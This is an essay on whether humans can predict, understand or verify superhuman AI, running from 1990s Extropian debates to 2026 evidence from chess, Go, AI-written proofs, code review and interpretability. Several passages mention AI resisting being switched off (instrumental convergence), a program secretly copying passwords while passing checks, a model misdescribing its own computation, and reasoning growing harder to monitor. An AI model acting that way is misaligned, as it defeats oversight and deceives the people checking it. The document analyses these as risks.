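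Hanson's reply works well against the goldfish comparison but less well against the chimpanzee one. Chimpanzees can learn signs and solve simple problems, so they have some ability to abstract, but nobody has taught one algebra. His argument also shows only that people have crossed one important threshold, and it doesn't rule out higher ones. Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

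### Universal computers and universal explainers

Damien Sullivan gave a reason to think that no further line separates people from more capable minds. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. He proved that one "universal" machine can do whatever any other such machine can, given the right instructions and enough tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same rules. If a superhuman mind is a computer program, a person could therefore work through everything it does, given enough time and paper.

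Sullivan concluded that minds above ours would differ from us only in degree, as a Pentium processor differs from the much older 8086. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought human minds were already like the computer. He also objected that believers in an incomprehensible AI rely on the Church–Turing thesis to argue that machines can think, and then expect the machine to do something no computer can. This objection is fair to some believers, but not to Vinge, who told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhuman minds to compute with infinite numbers or discover first causes.

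The physicist David Deutsch defended a broader version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If another mind has only more speed or memory, he argues, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If it could grasp explanations that we could never understand, even with help, part of the world would be inexplicable to us. Deutsch considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

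But carrying out the steps of a program is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Many philosophers reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the man inside still wouldn't understand it.

The amount of work is another problem. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A person doing one calculation per second would need about 630 million years to work through one second of this activity. Anyone who could live that long and keep track of the calculations would not be a person in any ordinary sense.

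Deutsch can answer that computers would supply the speed and memory. But if the computers do nearly all the work, the person is like the man in Searle's room, who follows rules for handling symbols without understanding what they mean. The computers might instead become part of the person's own mind, but then that person is more than human. Vinge could accept this second possibility, since he thought that enhanced people might cope easily with the change. Universal computation therefore gives us a reason to doubt that better minds will always be beyond our understanding, but it doesn't show that people as they are now could understand them.

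### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989) that there are probably some things humans can never understand. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that thing. A monkey may understand things that are closed to a rat, and we understand things that are closed to the monkey. Evolution produced our minds too, so McGinn saw no reason to expect that we could understand everything.

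McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We form our concepts of consciousness by introspection, which doesn't reveal neurons, and our concepts of the brain by observation, which doesn't reveal experiences. McGinn thought that inferences from those observations would lead only to more physical concepts, so he concluded that neither method would ever reveal the property that connects the brain to consciousness. He believed that this property was perfectly natural and that a different sort of mind might understand it easily.

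Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey understands neither questions about electrons nor their answers, so electrons don't even puzzle it. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, which puts them in a much better position.

This is a good reply for problems we can state, but it doesn't cover questions that nobody is able to ask. David Wolpert considers such questions in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He treats human language as perhaps our most important "cognitive prosthesis", a tool that extends what the mind can do, but thinks it is "horribly limited" and so limits our thinking. If he is right, Hanson and Deutsch may have overestimated how general human language is, and they might be unable to notice the mistake because they would have to use the same language to find it.

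Nobody can give a clear example of an idea that is closed to all people, because explaining the idea would show that people can understand it. Consciousness is only a suspected case, and scientists may yet explain it. Sullivan conceded that if he was wrong about this, he might never know. Closure in principle is therefore possible, but we have little evidence for it.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge had no decisive argument for the strong claim, and over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" of superhuman minds increasingly plausible.

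Vinge suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. Beneath it, a vast unconscious system would gather and combine information, much as our brains do before an idea comes to us. The creature would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge based this picture on Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simpler agents.

A superhuman mind might be hard to understand because its self-aware part never had access to the reasons for its decisions, and so couldn't explain them. Something similar happens in people, since an experienced doctor can sometimes recognise an illness before she can say which signs led her to it.

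Vinge still defended the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. Hanson answered that Vinge had mostly persuaded him not to take "unknowable" literally, and granted that machines might think in ways radically different from ours. But Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarised a later talk in which Vinge still expected a change so profound that what came after it was unknowable.

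### Predicting outcomes without predicting moves

Hal Finney argued that we might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thinking behind them, and he used insects as an example. Insects don't understand people, but they probably don't understand anything else either, so he asked whether their instinctive model of the world works as well for people as for other things. He thought it was reasonably effective. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people who want to catch them, and fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans.

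But his examples are mostly of species that did well. A farmer's decision to plough its meadow might matter more to a butterfly than any other human action, and the butterfly can't predict that by instinct.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable in a useful sense if we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, the evidence made it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen thought science could support similar judgements about superhuman minds. Such a mind almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light, because special relativity implies that those signals could be used to send messages into the past. In 1982 physicists discovered that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts known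 since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

Thinking has limits too. Nielsen mentioned the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which asks for the output of a circuit given only a compressed description of it. A few hundred bits can describe a circuit with more parts than atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no method on an ordinary computer can solve all cases of this problem efficiently, and more intelligence would not change that.

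Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. Still, a mind subject to all these limits could cure every disease or poison every river. Nielsen wasn't sure we could say much about future politics or economics.

Bostrom thought we could predict more if we knew what a superintelligence valued. People would create the first one, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. Bostrom imagined a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies a particular value. A superintelligence that cared only about park benches would turn as much matter as it could into park benches, whatever methods it used.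 He accepted that we might not be able to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or imagine what that pleasure would feel like.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to show how people can predict that a more capable mind will succeed without predicting its exact actions. According to *Vinge law*, if you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play equally well by making the same moves. A weaker player can't do this, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

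Yudkowsky sharpened the example in a 2008 blog post. He imagined a machine that chooses its chess moves at random, with the same probabilities that an amateur would assign to the moves of Garry Kasparov, one of the best players in history. The amateur is equally uncertain about the next move in both cases, but expects Kasparov to win and the machine to lose, because he knows that Kasparov chooses moves in order to win.

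The forecast depends on knowing the player's goal as well as his skill. In losing chess, a variant of the game, the aim is to get rid of all your pieces. A spectator who knows that a player is brilliant, but not which game he is playing, can't tell whether he is trying to keep his pieces or lose them. The player's skill makes the possible outcomes more extreme, because he will probably succeed at whichever he tries.

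Bostrom's forecast has the same weakness if nobody knows the superintelligence's values. In 1998 he thought this would happen only if its creators made a serious mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares now expect it to be the normal result of current training methods. If twenty sets of values seem equally likely, so do the twenty futures they would lead to.

We could still predict whatever those futures have in common. More energy and materials help with almost any goal, and a system will usually fail to reach its goal if someone switches it off. We can therefore expect most superintelligences to acquire resources and resist interference, a tendency that Bostrom later called "instrumental convergence". The same reasoning supports his 1998 prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But there could be exceptions, such as a mind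 that wanted to leave the rest of the universe as it was.

### Running out of time

In July 1998, James Ganong told the Extropians that people trying to understand posthumans were like children trying to understand adults, and concluded that people could say nothing meaningful about posthumans. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, drew the opposite conclusion, because understanding the adult world is a child's full-time job and almost all children succeed at it. Humanity had spent only a tiny fraction of its time thinking about posthumans, so Hanson thought it could learn much more by trying harder.

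Children come to understand the adult world partly because it changes slowly compared with the length of childhood. Suppose someone can absorb new science as fast as people now produce it. If machines made research ten times as fast, she would fall nine years further behind every year. After a decade she would have 90 years of reading left, even if she could understand every idea in it.

A group could do better by dividing the work. Sullivan pointed out that people already said no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and Hanson argued that humanity as a whole had no limit on the complexity it could handle. But specialists need time to learn from one another, and a group that understands every part may not include anyone who sees how the parts fit together. If machine research kept accelerating, the group would have to keep growing to follow it.

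Alexander Chislenko thought that most people had already reached this point. He wrote that hardly anyone had tried to understand how technology and society develop together, so most people would find the future about as confusing as the present. He preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", whose position depends on the observer.

### Checking work that we can't follow

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take years of computing, but a computer can check them in an instant by multiplying them together.

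Asking questions can also help. For example, a colour-blind woman can test a friend's claim that two balls are red and green, even though they look identical to her. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If her friend can't see a difference, he has a 50 per cent chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If he is right twenty times in a row, she can be almost certain that he sees a difference, without learning what red looks like.

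Adi Shamir extended this idea in 1990 by proving that a checker with limited computing power can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take an astronomically long time. The checker must be able to ask a more powerful system random questions. If the system's original answer is wrong, its replies will almost certainly contradict each other.

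This is strong evidence against the claim that people could never check superhuman work. But Shamir's method requires an exact problem, and nobody knows how to turn "this policy will make people happier" into one. People could therefore check a superintelligence's factorisation much more easily than its political advice. Checking can also miss harm that the question doesn't cover. For example, a program might produce all the right answers while secretly copying its user's passwords.

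### Planning for minds we can't predict

Anders Sandberg considered the idea of an unknowable transcension dangerous because it tends to end discussion. People say that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as religious believers may say that something is the will of God. He thought this made people feel helpless. Bostrom called unpredictability a "mental block" and said that if we couldn't foresee the consequences of our actions, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

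Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to attempt such analysis. Vinge didn't exactly rebuke them, but replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

These complaints are about the effects of believing in unknowability, so they can't show that the belief is false. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, thought confidence was the greater danger. He argued that forecasts covering decades of dramatic growth give people the illusion that they can plan their future sensibly.

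Leitl's warning is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but some decisions don't require detailed predictions. Someone playing a much stronger chess player can't prepare for every move, but can refuse to bet money on the game. Similarly, before superintelligence exists, people can decide whether to build it, what goals to try to give it and what evidence to demand before acting on its advice. Bostrom's argument about values makes the choice of goals especially important.

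### Which claims depend on takeoff speed

In 1998, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether the world might become unknowable to us from the question of how soon. He asked whether his critics would accept that it might happen in a million or a billion years. He argued that anyone who said yes was objecting only to the timing. We can apply the same test to the four claims by comparing a takeoff that lasts a week with one that lasts a century.

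| Claim | How well it survives | What changes if takeoff lasts a century |
|---|---|---|
| People can't predict such minds | True of many particular actions, but not of all outcomes | Nothing, since a stronger player's moves are hard to predict even in a slow game |
| People can't understand them in principle | Possible, but with little evidence | Nothing, since a longer lesson doesn't help a goldfish |
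| People can't understand them in time | Likely in a fast takeoff | People have much longer to study and divide the work |
| People can't check their work | True of some open-ended advice, false of many exact claims | Nothing, unless the only obstacle is a lack of time |

If a superintelligence recommends a drug and doctors need thirty years to rule out late side effects, they could finish the trial during a takeoff that lasts a century but not during one that lasts a week. In the shorter takeoff, they know how to check the recommendation but don't have time, so the problem falls under the claim about time. A slower takeoff wouldn't help them check advice they had no way to test.

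## What people have understood of machines that outperform them

Machines already beat every human player at chess and Go, and in 2026 they began to settle mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Each case is a small test of whether people can predict the machines' work, understand it in principle, understand it in time, or at least check it.

### Chess: learning without a full explanation

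Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero can't describe its ideas, so the researchers looked for them in its internal activity. The program explores many continuations from a position and picks the one it rates highest. Each position along the way produces a long list of numbers in its neural network. The researchers compared the lists along the chosen continuation, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻, and searched for a list of weights, v, such that

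v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, so v acts as a score that is never lower for the better plan. To keep each idea simple, they chose the v whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero.

Each v was a candidate concept. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on new positions. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because they did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

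The grandmasters tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. The correct answer was the choice AlphaZero itself had made, so the lesson made them better at predicting the program, though they still missed more than half the time.

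In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn immediately chases it away. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, although the bishop move seems wasted. AlphaZero can later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster missed the idea and moved the bishop straight to the square it would have retreated to. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others that illustrate the same concept. Still, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, so people can learn from AlphaZero without being able to fully explain what they have learned.

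The study was small, and no comparison group tried the new puzzles without the lesson. Part of what the grandmasters learned may have been just to look for strange moves. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support such a general claim, because the researchers selected concepts that a weaker program could learn and may have discarded any that were too difficult for people.

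### Go: better moves after AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman Go programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later superhuman program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Each grade is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the player's chance of winning is lower than it would have been with KataGo's choice. If KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning with its own choice and 52 per cent with the player's, the move scores 97.

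The professionals' moves improved little for 66 years and then became much better after 2016 and 2017. Several tests suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. The moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99 per cent of games had departed from every recorded game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, which would have taken them out of any memorised sequence.

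New moves, meaning the first move in each game that departed from all recorded games, improved more than other moves after the programs arrived. Before then, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, they gained about 1.11 points while other moves gained about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. The evidence that the programs themselves caused it is stronger. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

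Professional Go players have learned from Go programs but have not caught up with them. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That gap implies that the program would win about 1,600 games for each one it lost.

### Mathematics: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

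OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a machine-checkable proof. Confidence in the rest depends on people reading the arguments.

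Hardly anyone could follow OpenAI's mathematics papers at first. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after their release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proof came with a machine check, but Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, thought it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician calls another of the papers so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away.

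These complaints could mean that the ideas are too hard for the readers or just that the papers are badly written. Moshkovitz's objection to "name dropping" of earlier work without proper discussion is about the writing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes OpenAI's promise to improve the presentation of future papers.

### How a proof can be certain but obscure

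The first odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²

so the rule also holds for the next case. It holds for the first case, because 1 = 1², and therefore for all of them. Someone could check every line of this algebra and still wonder why odd numbers make squares. A picture explains it. To enlarge a square of n by n dots, we add n dots along one side, n along another and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1.

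Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, lets a computer check that each step of an enormously long proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't require a picture or any understanding of what the theorem is about, so a proof can pass even if nobody knows why it works.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A mistake in one definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the easy version. People also have to check that the Lean code and the written paper contain the same proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code and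 the paper did not match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but a mathematician could have spent weeks on the paper without learning why the verified proof works.

The most careful review so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its Lean version, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Head Topics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* adds that they used OpenAI's Astra model to help them understand the code. Their judgement therefore depended partly on a model made by the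 company whose claim they were assessing.

More results arrived before mathematicians had worked through the earlier ones. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but that no full review by human mathematicians was yet on record. OpenAI released nine more papers the next day.

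72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes two other cases. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The summary reports that researchers verified the proof soon afterwards but doesn't describe how. Nobody had yet confirmed the other proof, announced in October, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that this result had simplified his own work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof. He can use the theorem without understanding why it is true, but if the proof contains an error, his own work may be wrong too.

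Outsiders also can't confirm how OpenAI got its results. The company says a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can test the model themselves.

### Software: more code and less reading

Programmers can usually understand code that AI writes, because it uses languages that people invented and does jobs that people specified. But companies now produce so much of it that programmers may not read it all.

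*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review). The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer to 44.3, and AI was writing about 90 per cent of them by the end.

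The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of changes tripled, so unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. Quality did not collapse by the available measures. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that becomes difficult to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

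Something similar is happening in open-source code for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that someone other than the author reviews about 80 per cent of the changes that show no sign of AI use. For the developers who automate the most, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate has fallen from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

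AI can also help with the reading. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand proposed changes or guide their review, but the results don't suggest that this solves the problem of volume. People who use AI this way often rely on one system to explain the work of another.

### Reading the systems themselves

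Researchers can also try to understand an AI system by tracing what happens inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. They could tell that this explanation was wrong only because they had traced the computation.

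Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how the same model determines where to break a line of text. It represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in its internal space and compares this with the length of the line.

These explanations are impressive, but they cover tasks that people find easy. Anthropic said its tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. The reasoning that models write before answering is much quicker to read, but OpenAI has said that its newest model's written reasoning became harder to monitor.

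### A limit of principle or a lack of time?

| Field | What people can do with the machine's work | What mainly holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Learn from it and predict some of it | Ideas that are hard to spot or put into words |
| Mathematics | Check the formal proofs, but explain few of them | Poor writing, length and the number of results |
| Software | Explain and check most changes if they read them | Too many changes for the available reviewers |
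| The models' internal activity | Explain some simple behaviour | Hours of work for each short prompt |

Hanson argued that a general mind can learn about other kinds of minds if someone teaches it. The chess and Go results support him, because the best human players learned from programs far stronger than they were. But people invented both games, and a grandmaster, unlike Vinge's goldfish, already knows what every piece does and what counts as winning. AlphaZero's ideas are therefore new combinations of things the grandmaster understands.

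This kind of learning also seems unusual. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a "rare example" of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. All these systems outperform people in narrow fields or on tasks whose answers someone can check. Elsewhere it is hard even to tell how far ahead a machine is, since METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

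Mathematics is a harder test for Hanson, but two specialists see more continuity with human work than the unreadable papers suggest. The physicist Edward Witten, who co-wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, points out that the new proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people built. If they are right, these models are closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity, which thinks much as humans do but faster, than to his strong superhumanity.

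The evidence fits better with the claim that people will run out of time to understand the machines' results than with the claim that they could never understand them. If a team of specialists needed three months to understand one family of results, a hundred teams would need about eleven months to get through the 372 families from October, and OpenAI's model might produce thousands more in the meantime.

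This also supports the milder claim that Vinge kept in 1998, that progress would become harder to understand than past advances. Five physicists have now vouched for a theorem whose written proof they can't fully follow, although nobody has shown that it would remain obscure after longer study. Stronger evidence for a limit in principle on human understanding would be a proof that specialists still couldn't follow after years of work and repeated attempts to explain it clearly. The October proofs are too recent for anyone to know whether they include such a proof.
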